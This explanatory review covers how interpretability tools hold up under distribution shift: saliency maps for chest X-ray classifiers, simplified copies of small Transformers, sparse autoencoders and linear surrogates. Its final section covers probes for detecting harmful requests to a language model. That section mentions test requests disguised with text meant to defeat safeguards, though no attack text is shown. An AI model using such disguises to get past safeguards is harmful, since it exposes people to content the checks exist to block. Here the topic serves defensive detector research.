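The tests cover both users who suspect the tag, who can check whether it stands out in the explanation of a tagged image, and users who don't, who may look only at ordinary images, where nothing reveals the tag. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar the resulting saliency maps were, on a scale where two random images score close to 0 and identical images score 1. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The table shows the results for hand X-rays and the tag.

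| Comparison | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, compared with the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Sound network's map of a tagged image, compared with the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound networks' maps of untagged images, compared with each other | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the network did not rely on it as when it did. A user who saw the tag highlighted could therefore reject a sound network. When the planted shortcut was a blurred background, the faulty networks' maps matched it poorly, with scores of 0.21 and 0.13.

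Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row that the maps do not help users detect an unknown shortcut. This is convincing for guided backpropagation, whose maps barely differed between the two networks. The plain gradient maps did differ, but a user who has only the faulty network has nothing to compare its maps with. The test somewhat understates the chance of finding a visible shortcut, because someone reviewing a random sample of training images would probably come across the tag.

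They tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept, defined by example images the user supplies. It detected the tag and the stripes when users tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but had difficulty detecting the blur. Its scores for medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal that the network was using a tag. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It ranked more tagged images highly when the new image was also tagged, so the user again has to choose the right image.

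In the last experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without a warning about possible shortcuts, explanations made people more doubtful of the faulty classifier, but not enough to reject it. Its median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who saw any of the three kinds of explanation. After a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2.

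Other researchers are more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanation methods on unknown shortcuts in a different way, and argues that some may be effective. Newer methods can also search a longer list of concepts. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), researchers used a model that handles both text and images to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the concepts it relied on most was "wiring", which turned out to mean pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Nobody had to suspect wires in particular, but someone still had to look at the example images and recognise that wires are evidence of a doctor's concern, not of disease.

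### Saliency maps that look right

An explanation that exposes a marker gives people something to investigate. It is less clear what they should conclude when a map highlights the lungs, as it should. Viviano and colleagues studied this question by training networks to detect an enlarged heart in images from NIH and PadChest, a Spanish collection. In one version, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest in the training data and from NIH in the test data. The AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.93 when sick patients came equally from both.

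They then tried several training methods meant to stop the networks from using the edges of the image. One raised the overlap between the saliency maps and the central area from 0.40 to 0.62, but the AUC rose only to 0.73. Another, which scrambled the edges during training, left the overlap at about 0.40 but raised the AUC to 0.77. In a second task, where the networks could use the angle of the X-ray as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, the method with the best-placed maps had an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. The results varied a lot between training runs, so small differences mean little, but someone choosing a network by its maps could easily have picked a worse one.

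The largest test so far asks whether a map can reveal that a particular prediction is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images and examined 303,768 decisions by each, at NIH, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Depending on the network and site, between 47% and 66% of the findings they flagged were false alarms. For each one, the researchers calculated

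E = (share of the map's total that falls on the chest) / (share of the image that the chest occupies).

If the chest fills half of the image and contains 80% of the highlighting, E is 1.6. A value of 1 means the highlighting is no more concentrated on the chest than elsewhere. If maps that look right tend to accompany correct predictions, E should be higher for correct flags than for false alarms. The table shows how well E separated the two for one of the networks, DenseNet-121, compared with the network's confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

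| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration on the chest (E) | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Network's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

Confidence predicted errors modestly well everywhere, while E was useful only in Hanoi. Adding E to a confidence-based warning system calibrated at NIH never helped noticeably. It made the system worse in Hanoi, because more concentrated maps had accompanied errors slightly more often at NIH but did so less often in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues think the pattern reversed largely because the networks flagged a different mix of diseases in Hanoi.

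The way DenseNet-121 works helps to explain why its false alarms look convincing. Before negative values are removed, the numbers in its GradCAM map add up to

Σ M(u, v) = HW · (z − b),

where H and W are the height and width of the map, z is the score for the disease and b is a constant. The map therefore shows how the score is distributed over the image and offers no independent check on it. A high score requires strong evidence somewhere, and in false alarms this was usually in the chest, just as in correct predictions.

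The study measured only whether the highlighting fell on the chest, so a network that relied on a tube in the chest would have scored well. Chapagai and colleagues also did not ask radiologists, who might notice problems that E does not capture, to use the maps. Even so, a map that highlights the right part of the body is weak evidence that a prediction is correct.

### What images from another hospital reveal

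The most direct way to find out whether a classifier works at another hospital is to test it on labelled images from there. Such tests can reveal failures that no saliency map would show. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 still did fairly well at ranking patients with fluid in the lungs above those without it (AUC about 0.83). But with the threshold Chapagai and colleagues had chosen at NIH, it detected only 0.8% of the patients with fluid, compared with 42.4% at NIH. A new threshold could correct much of this, and a few hundred labelled local images might be enough to set one.

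Results from outside hospitals still need interpretation, because the labels can differ as well as the images. The networks' average AUC was higher in Hanoi than at NIH, probably because five radiologists agreed on each Hanoi label, whereas software extracted the NIH labels from written reports. Zech and colleagues warn that their software counted Mount Sinai patients as positive when a radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

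Some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a classifier can use it and still pass the outside test. Researchers can look for such shortcuts by editing the images. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds signs of disease to real X-rays or removes them. Researchers used it to find classifiers that relied on one disease to predict another. Training on a mixture of real and edited images reduced this reliance and improved results on images from two outside collections.

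The best-known shortcut of this kind is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Doctors everywhere use drains, so a classifier that detects them may do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network with an AUC of 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. The gap was much smaller (0.840 against 0.812) for classifiers they trained on top of MedCLIP, a model that learned from medical images and text. But the comparison depends on accurate drain labels, and software had supplied those for patients without a collapsed lung. When Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images from the dataset, they found drains in three labelled as having none.

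## Simplified copies of a network under changed conditions

A surrogate or other simplified copy of a network makes predictions that people can compare with the network's on any input. A saliency map makes no predictions, so the researchers studying X-ray classifiers could only check whether it highlighted the right part of the image. A copy that matches the network on familiar data may stop matching it elsewhere, and may then be more or less accurate than the network. Suppose a network is right about 75 of 100 inputs from a new setting, and the copy agrees with it on 90 of them. The copy could be right about as few as 65 inputs or as many as 85, depending on which is right when they disagree.

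### Bracket-matching languages

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) made such comparisons for small Transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. They began with Dyck languages, sets of strings in which every opening bracket has a closing bracket of the same type, such as `( [ ] ) { }`. The nesting depth at any point is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed, which gives 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0 for this string. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket and copy its type. Sentences and computer programs are nested in a similar way, but Dyck languages are simple enough that researchers can write down an algorithm that solves them and compare it with what a network learned.

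Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers on 200,000 strings of brackets, with 20 bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of 10. They then used three kinds of test string to measure how well the models predicted closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets.

- Seen structures repeat a training string's pattern of opening and closing but use other types of bracket. For example, `[ ( ) ] { }` has the same structure as the string above.
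- Unseen structures have a new pattern.
- Unseen depths come from a version of the language that allows nesting up to a depth of 20.

There are 16,796 ways to arrange ten pairs of brackets and about 9.7 million ways to arrange 15, so long strings almost never repeat a structure. The strings with seen structures were therefore short, with at most 30 brackets. Friedman and colleagues tested short and long strings with unseen structures separately to distinguish the effect of length from that of structure.

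The original networks were perfect on familiar strings and almost perfect on unseen structures. On unseen depths, they predicted about 75% of the closing brackets correctly.

A Transformer moves information between positions by means of attention heads. For each position i, a head computes a query vector qᵢ, and for each position j that it can look back to, a key vector kⱼ. The share of its attention that position i gives to position j is, leaving out a scaling constant,

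aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ).

In the trained networks, the first layer appeared to compute the depth at each position, and the second attended to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues used three methods to simplify the second layer.

- Dimensionality reduction finds the directions in which the keys and queries vary most, using a sample of 1,000 training strings. The copy keeps only the first few of these directions and discards the rest.
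- Clustering sorts the keys and queries from the same strings into groups and replaces each one with the centre of its group.
- One-hot attention gives all the attention to the highest-scoring position. It does not depend on any sample of data.

### Copies that fail where the original succeeds

Researchers often simplify a network by dimensionality reduction so that they can plot its representations and read an algorithm from the plots. When Friedman and colleagues reduced the keys and queries from 32 dimensions to four, the copy made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on seen structures but deviated considerably on unseen ones. The original was still almost always right on unseen structures, so most of the disagreements must have been mistakes by the copy. Anyone who relied on the copy would have underestimated how well the network generalizes. Copies made by clustering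 also matched the originals less well on unseen structures and depths.

The copies often attended to a position that was wrong by an even number of steps. These mistakes show that the simplification kept whether a depth was odd or even, a prominent feature of the keys and queries, but blurred the exact depth.

That might be enough for some strings and not for others. For example, a copy might represent only whether each depth is odd or even. After `( [ { }`, the current depth is 2, and the only opening bracket at an even depth is the square one, which is the right match. After `( [ { ( )`, the current depth is 3, and there are opening brackets at depths 1 and 3. Both depths are odd, so the copy's information does not determine whether to close the round bracket or the curly one. If most of the familiar strings were like the first example, the copy would look faithful.

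On nesting depths not seen in training, an eight-dimensional copy made much the same mistakes as the original network at shallower depths, but different mistakes beyond a depth of ten. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the network may use additional directions to represent deeper nesting, and that the decomposition drops these directions because the training strings contain no such depths.

### A copy that does better than the original

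The copies with one-hot attention closely matched the original networks on every test set except the one containing strings with unseen depths, where the copies were slightly more accurate. On those strings, the original often gave the right bracket the most attention but also gave too much to others. If the right bracket scores 6 and its only rival scores 3, the formula gives the right one 95% of the attention. If the rival scores 5.5, the right one gets only 62%, and information about the wrong bracket can change the prediction. One-hot attention gives the right bracket 100% in both cases.

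This simplification suits the task, because the correct algorithm needs exactly one opening bracket. But people who tested only the copy would overestimate how well the original network handles deep nesting. This also shows that a simplification can become less faithful in a new setting even if researchers did not fit it to data from the old one. Unsimplified attention can still be informative, as Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, where it helped predict which rule a network would follow on new inputs.

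### Predicting the next character of a program

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with somewhat larger Transformers that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these on about 202,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. They then simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the simplified copy and the original predicted the same character. Agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go functions, and the difference was statistically significant.

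The gap was largest for closing brackets and for words that had already appeared in the function. In one network, reducing a single head from 64 dimensions to 16 cut the copy's agreement with the original on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the unseen languages. This head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and raises the probability of whatever followed it. For example, if a function has already used the name `totalPrice` and now contains `totalP`, such a head makes `r` more likely. The copy was already inaccurate on repeated words in Java, so the change of language made an existing fault worse.

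These figures cover only characters that the original predicted correctly. Every disagreement was therefore an error by the copy, and the comparison could not have shown a copy doing better than the original. When the original was wrong, the two agreed less often overall, but the gap between Java and the other languages was generally smaller.

Some changes of setting produced no gap. The copies were about as faithful on deeply nested Java as on ordinary Java, possibly because programmers' choice of brackets is easy to guess from the surrounding code. Friedman and colleagues also trained networks to turn instructions such as "turn thrice" into a sequence of commands. Simplified copies matched these networks equally well on new combinations with the verb "jump", which the original network handled with about 99% accuracy. On sequences longer than any in training, where the original was about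 60% accurate, the copies showed a small but consistent gap.

The experiments used small networks and simplified one component at a time. An explanation of a large language model usually covers many components, so its errors might accumulate, though these results don't show how fast. They do show that high agreement on familiar data does not establish that a copy describes a network in general.

### Refitting an explanation to new text

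Friedman and colleagues thought that fitting the simplification to data from the new setting might reduce the gaps in some cases. But they warned that the simplification might still drop a feature that is important for generalisation, because such a feature can account for little of the variation.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, tried this remedy on sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which use a similar set of features to imitate the computation of one layer. Both rebuild a network's activations by adding up directions from a learned dictionary. If a new kind of text makes the network use directions the dictionary doesn't cover, the dictionary misses part of the activations. In the simplest case, where the activations lie at an angle θ to the space the dictionary covers, the share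 it misses is sin²θ, which is 3% at 10 degrees and 50% at 45 degrees.

Their method rotates the dictionary towards the directions that the network uses on the new text, then adjusts it to rebuild the new activations more accurately. It needs only about 2,000 activations and no labels. To test it, they replaced a layer's real output with the transcoder's reconstruction. A faithful copy would leave the language model's prediction loss unchanged, so they measured how much the loss changed.

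| New text | GPT-2 Small, original transcoder | GPT-2 Small, realigned | Pythia-1.4B, original transcoder | Pythia-1.4B, realigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages newer than the model | 0.0281 | 0.0167 | 0.0278 | 0.0269 |
| Financial filings | 0.0201 | 0.0009 | 0.0300 | 0.0230 |
| Prompts that induce false answers | 0.0473 | 0.0014 | 0.0354 | 0.0276 |

Realignment always helped, but much more for GPT-2 Small than for the larger Pythia-1.4B. With a sparse autoencoder for the even larger Llama-3.1-8B, realignment lowered the change in loss on the last kind of text only from 0.0652 to 0.0602. Because all of these comparisons use new text, they show that a better explanation was available for that text, but they don't measure how much faithfulness the original had lost.

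The geometry is also only part of the problem. Lim and colleagues removed the 32 most important features and measured how far GPT-2's score for its predicted word fell, since removing features that matter should have a large effect. Rotation alone aligned the dictionary perfectly but reduced the drop from 0.74 to 0.44. Adding the further adjustment raised it to 0.96.

A realigned dictionary's features switch on for the same text as before, but each now stands for a changed direction in the network. A label that someone gave a feature after studying familiar text may therefore no longer describe the feature's effect. Realignment also requires some text from the new setting, so people can use it to repair an explanation after conditions change, but not to learn beforehand that the explanation will fail.

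### A linear copy of a house-price network

The bracket experiments judged copies mainly by whether they agreed with the network. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, also compared copies with the correct answers. Each copy was a linear surrogate g, fitted to a neural network's predictions f(x) instead of to the data. Eshbaugh measured its faithfulness by

λ = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)),

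which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy that does no better than always giving the network's average prediction.

High faithfulness did not guarantee accuracy even on familiar data. On medical insurance costs, a surrogate had a λ of 0.92 but explained only 67% of the variation in actual costs. The network explained 87%, and a linear model fitted directly to the costs explained 78%. Someone who wanted a readable formula for insurance costs would therefore have got a more accurate one by fitting it to the costs than by copying the network.

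Eshbaugh used California housing data to test the network and its surrogate under changed conditions. Both learned only from homes in the middle 80% of the income range and were then tested on the poorest and richest tenths. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so lower is better.

| Income group | Network's RMSE | Surrogate's RMSE | Difference | Faithfulness (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
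| Middle 80% | 0.519 | 0.718 | +0.199 | about 0.65 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.548 | 0.676 | +0.128 | 0.289 |
| Highest 10% | 0.927 | 0.841 | −0.086 | about 0.65 |

The copy was worse than the network within the training range and among the lowest incomes, but better among the highest. It was better there because the network deteriorated more, with an error 79% higher than in the middle group, compared with 17% higher for the copy. The advantage is uncertain, since Eshbaugh gives the network's error in this group as 0.927 ± 0.069, a margin almost as large as the 0.086 difference between the two errors.

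The copy's faithfulness to the network did not indicate which of the two would predict better. Faithfulness was about the same in the middle and highest income groups, although the ranking of the two models reversed between those groups. It was much lower in the lowest income group, yet the copy's accuracy was closer to the network's there than in the middle group.

Eshbaugh takes the low λ among the poorest homes as a sign that the network behaves very nonlinearly there. It might partly reflect the denominator of λ, which is the variance of the network's predictions. If the average squared disagreement is 0.35 and the variance is 1, λ is 0.65. If the disagreement stays the same but the variance falls to 0.49, λ drops to 0.29. Predictions for a narrow group of homes could easily vary less, which would lower λ even if the copy imitated the network just as accurately. *Target-Model Skill in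 Explainable AI* (2026) makes the related point that a surrogate's score depends on the distribution of inputs used to evaluate it. A single figure for faithfulness is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know which inputs it covers.

The housing results do not include a linear model fitted directly to prices. Such a model might have matched or beaten the copy among the richest homes. If so, the copy's advantage would come from being linear, and learning from the network would have contributed nothing.

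### When a linear rule beats a flexible one

Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, worked out a condition under which a linear rule predicts better in a new setting. Let s be the old setting and t the new one. In each setting e, the best possible prediction is the average outcome for cases with inputs x. Lin and colleagues write it as

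m_e(x) = ℓ(x) + g_e(x),

where ℓ is a linear part common to both settings and g_e is a nonlinear part that may differ. They measure the size of a function by ‖g‖² = E[g(X)²], and the overlap of two functions by ⟨g, h⟩ = E[g(X)h(X)].

The flexible rule learns everything in the old setting, so it predicts ℓ + g_s. The linear rule predicts only ℓ. In the new setting the best prediction is ℓ + g_t, so the flexible rule is off by g_t − g_s and the linear rule by g_t. Beyond the random noise that no rule can avoid, their average squared errors are

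‖g_t − g_s‖² for the flexible rule and ‖g_t‖² for the linear rule.

Expanding the square and subtracting gives

flexible − linear = ‖g_s‖² − 2⟨g_s, g_t⟩ = ‖g_s‖² (1 − 2A), where A = ⟨g_s, g_t⟩ / ‖g_s‖².

The linear rule is better when this difference is positive, which happens when A, the carry-over coefficient, is below one half. A is 1 if the old nonlinear pattern continues at full strength, 0 if nothing like it remains, and negative if it reverses.

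Suppose, for example, that x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that g_s(x) = √2(x² − 1). This curve has size ‖g_s‖ = 2 and no linear part. In the new setting, the curve is multiplied by A.

| Carry-over A | Size of the curve in the new setting | Excess error, flexible rule | Excess error, linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
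| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

With a carry-over of 0.25, the flexible rule predicts a curve of size 2, but the actual curve has size 0.5, so the rule's excess error is (2 − 0.5)² = 2.25. The linear rule predicts no curve, so its excess error is 0.5² = 0.25. If the new setting also contained a nonlinear pattern unrelated to the old one, both errors would rise by the same amount, and the linear rule's would still be smaller.

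Because g_s has no linear part, the best linear surrogate for the flexible rule is ℓ, the linear rule itself. Leaving out a pattern the model uses makes a surrogate unfaithful to the model, but it can also make the surrogate more accurate than the model in a new setting where that pattern no longer holds.

The proof needs several assumptions.

- The inputs have the same distribution in both settings, although their relationship to the outcome may change.
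- The linear part is the same in both settings, and the nonlinear parts are uncorrelated with every linear function of the inputs.
- The remaining noise averages zero for any given inputs.
- People judge predictions by squared error.

Both rules are also perfectly learned. With limited data, a flexible model usually has more estimation error. If V_F and V_L are the average squared estimation errors of the flexible and linear models, the linear one has the lower expected error when

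A < 1/2 + (V_F − V_L) / (2‖g_s‖²).

In the example, if V_F is 1 and V_L is 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Lin and colleagues caution that this formula also requires strong assumptions about how the estimation errors relate to the true patterns.

### Why the condition does not explain the housing test

The housing test violates the assumption of unchanged inputs. Eshbaugh split the homes by income, which is one of the inputs, so the richest homes lie outside the training range. The proposition does not apply to those homes, so the surrogate's lower error on them is not evidence that the carry-over coefficient was below one half.

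When the inputs change, the best straight line can change even if the relationship between inputs and outcome does not. Suppose the outcome is always x². For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is x − 1/6. Between 1 and 2, it is 3x − 13/6. At x = 2, the first line predicts about 1.8, while a model that had learned the curve would predict the true value, 4. But a flexible network trained only on inputs from 0 to 1 has no data on how the curve continues, so its predictions beyond 1 could be better or worse than the line's. Something similar may have happened with the richest homes, where the training data did not constrain the network. Eshbaugh's results do not show whether it did, or whether prices there also followed a different pattern.

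### Stable curves and linear shortcuts

Lin and colleagues suggest one reason why a nonlinear pattern might not hold in a new setting. An outcome may depend on an unrecorded factor, such as a patient's true state of health, which a model can only infer from the recorded inputs. If another hospital measures or selects patients differently, the same test results may indicate a different state of health. The best estimate the model can make of that factor then changes, even if the factor affects the outcome exactly as before.

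Missing information also weakens complicated patterns more than simple ones. If the recorded input and the true state are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, a straight-line effect of the state keeps half its size when people predict from the input. A quadratic component keeps a quarter and a cubic one an eighth. This makes curves harder to learn, but they fail in a new setting only if the link between the input and the true state changes.

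The same change can mislead a linear model. In the pneumonia data, treatment was a missing factor of this kind, and the logistic regression learned the misleading asthma pattern along with the more complex models. Linearity gave no protection because a yes-or-no input such as asthma needs only one weight. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also acknowledge that discarding a stable nonlinear relationship only makes predictions worse, and that with enough data from several settings, a flexible model may learn to keep the stable curves and drop the others. Additive models like the one for pneumonia fall between linear and flexible models and can keep a few well-supported curves. To choose among these models, Lin and colleagues recommend holding out whole hospitals, regions or periods instead of relying on a random split.

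A simplified copy of a network need not be linear. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) trained a network on the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions are chaotic, so small errors grow quickly. They hid the system's three variables inside a larger set of measurements, and the network had to recover a compact description and predict how it would change. They then replaced the part that predicts the change with short formulas fitted to its inputs and outputs.

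The network predicted better than the formulas on the single trajectory used for training, but the formulas had a substantially lower average error on 200 new trajectories from random starting points. This was true both as the formulas were first fitted and after further training of the surrounding model. Tan and colleagues think the network had overfitted its one trajectory by learning piecemeal rules. The formulas were not the true Lorenz equations, partly because the network had learned its own system of coordinates. But the true dynamics are nonlinear and the same on every trajectory, so a linear copy would have discarded the structure that carries over to new trajectories. The new trajectories came from the same simulated system, so this was a milder change than a move to another hospital.

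Readable programs that control a robot or play a game are also said to handle new situations better than neural networks do. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) finds that neural networks can also generalise on the benchmark problems used to support this claim, if they receive inputs as sparse as the programs' and a suitable reward during training. Some of the programs' apparent advantage on these benchmarks came from ignoring distracting inputs, and engineers can give an opaque network the same advantage by removing those inputs. The paper proposes testing programs on problems that require structures networks struggle to learn, such as a stack, the last-in, first-out memory that lets an ordinary program match brackets nested to any depth.

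## Detecting harmful requests with human-readable features

A detector of harmful requests to a language model has to handle unfamiliar wording, because people keep finding new ways to disguise such requests. In the March 2025 post *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether such a detector transfers better when it relies on a few human-readable features. The features came from sparse autoencoders, one of the two kinds of dictionary that Lim and colleagues realigned for new text.

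### Probes and sparse autoencoders

When a language model reads a request, each layer represents the text so far as a list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the list,

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b))).

Engineers fit the weights w and the constant b to a set of labelled requests and leave the language model unchanged. A probe takes little compute to train and run, but its weights are hard to interpret because individual activations rarely have a clear meaning.

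A sparse autoencoder tries to express the same activations in readable terms. It has a dictionary of directions vᵢ and approximates x by adding up a few of them:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ.

Each direction is a feature, and its strength fᵢ(x) is zero for most features on any one input. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the passages where it is strongest. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used dictionaries with 64 times as many directions as there are numbers in x, and trained them to minimise

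‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ(x)|.

The first term measures the error of the approximation. The second term grows as more features become active or as they get stronger, and λ sets how much the second term counts.

Suppose x = (3, 4), c = 0 and λ = 1. With a single feature along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the lowest value of the objective is 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75, at a strength of 4.5. With one feature along each axis instead, the lowest value is 0.5 + 6 = 6.5. If many activations lie along (0.6, 0.8), training will therefore tend to produce a dictionary that contains this direction. Even then, the approximation is slightly wrong, because an exact match would need a strength of 5. The objective has no term for harm or for text unlike the training text.

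### The prediction and the test

A probe that uses all the activations can pick up many subtle coincidences in its training data. Smith and colleagues assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that the autoencoder would have features for them. A probe restricted to those features should then ignore the coincidences and transfer better.

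They tested this on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Google's open-weight model, with 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The out-of-distribution data came from different collections and included harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. The team also disguised some harmful requests with text meant to defeat a model's safeguards, and placed some harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words. The out-of-distribution examples used disguises and harmless tasks that did not appear in training.

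The team compared each readable feature's average strength on harmful and harmless training examples, kept the k features with the largest differences, and fitted a probe to those. Another way of choosing the features gave similar results.

The ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. Probes on a single feature could not fit the training data well. Probes on about 20 features matched the linear probe on in-distribution data but did distinctly worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

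Google's published autoencoders may have done worse than the linear probe because they had learned from ordinary text instead of the model's conversations. Training them further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. New autoencoders trained only on chat data did about as well.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the full approximation x̂, which contains everything the autoencoder preserves. These probes still scored lower than probes on the original activations (see table), so limiting the probe to a few features was not the whole problem.

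| Autoencoder | Training | Test, familiar data | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published version | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the published version, the loss was about 27 times as large out of distribution as on familiar test data. If these scores are AUCs, like the others, a probe on x̂ would rank a harmless request above a harmful one in about 5% of pairs, compared with 0.1% for the original activations. The autoencoder had discarded information that made little difference to the probe's accuracy on familiar data but mattered more out of distribution.

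The linear probe's success also has limits. AUC measures only how well the probe ranks requests. A developer who wants to block requests needs a threshold too, and it may fail under new conditions, as it did for the X-ray classifier at Stanford. The test included only two unfamiliar kinds of disguise, and an attacker can keep trying new ones.

### Shortcuts that the features exposed

The features were more useful for finding faults in the data. Among the features that best separated the two training collections, the team found one that responded to question marks. The harmless collection contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. The collections also differed in formatting, such as how often a text ended with a bracket. The team removed these differences before the main test.

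This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the autoencoders, because the linear probe would presumably have learned the same shortcuts from the uncleaned data. But it also shows a weakness in the original prediction. A question-mark feature is readable, but a method that picks the features with the largest differences in the training data would choose it early. A person still has to decide that the feature is irrelevant, as with "aquatic background" in the bird classifiers.

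Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found similar faults in other datasets. In a collection of human and AI-written text, one of the best features responded to punctuation, because the AI text more often ended with a full stop and the human text with a space. They could also find this without an autoencoder, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million words and word fragments and looking at where it responded most. In a separate post, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that the autoencoder's features made such faults considerably easier to find. They also thought the probe method could miss a shortcut that was only the second or third most important feature.

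### Tests on other tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines. Two of the researchers also worked on the DeepMind project, so the studies are not fully independent. The team expected readable features to help when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, but found no consistent advantage. For eight tasks, they also tested the probes on 300 examples from a changed setting, such as another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Ordinary probes generally did better on these examples too.

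To find out why the readable features transferred badly in three tasks, they had a language model rank the eight features in each probe by relevance, based on their descriptions. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the out-of-distribution AUC by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the change of setting, so shortcuts explained only a small part of the failure.

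In one of these tasks, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature had the description "mentions of living rooms" and an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 on French translations of the sentences. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. Someone who relied on the description would have expected the feature to work in both languages.

A theorem in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) helps explain why using few features was not enough. Suppose the correct rule and the learned rule both depend on only a few features. If those features have the same distribution in the old and new settings, a learned rule that works well in the old setting will also work in the new one, however much everything else changes. The "living room" feature did not meet this condition, because it was active in English sentences that contained the phrase and inactive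 in French ones.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to detect whether a model could answer a question. The researchers trained probes on 2,000 questions about short passages. On similar questions, linear probes were about 90% accurate and the best single features about 80%. Neither method was reliable on other kinds of question. Both did well on equations that might contain an undefined variable, but on questions about the ages of people who might or might not be famous, a few features did well while the linear probe did badly.

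Heindrich and colleagues found that good features for the other kinds of question often existed, but the search on the original questions did not select them. Combining more features improved accuracy on the original questions but did not beat the best single feature on the other kinds. A researcher could therefore have a dictionary that contains the right feature but be unable to recognise it before seeing data from the new setting.

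### Why the features change

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for their result. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of concepts, especially since it depends on the values of whoever labels the requests. The autoencoder might also have missed some of the relevant concepts, or represented shortcuts as clearly as the real signal. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations, and they were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe.

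*SynthSAEBench* (2026) removes some of this uncertainty by using artificial activations whose true features are known. Linear probes detected these features with an average F1 score of 0.974, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The best autoencoder scored about 0.88. The probes had the advantage of labels, but the result shows that autoencoders can represent a feature imperfectly even when the feature is known to exist.

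*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. A network can represent more concepts than it has activations if only a few concepts are active at a time, but the directions representing them then overlap. If 100 of a million possible concepts are active at once, a nonlinear method can in principle recover them from about 920 activations, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical layer has 4,096 activations, which would be enough for the nonlinear method but too few for the linear one.

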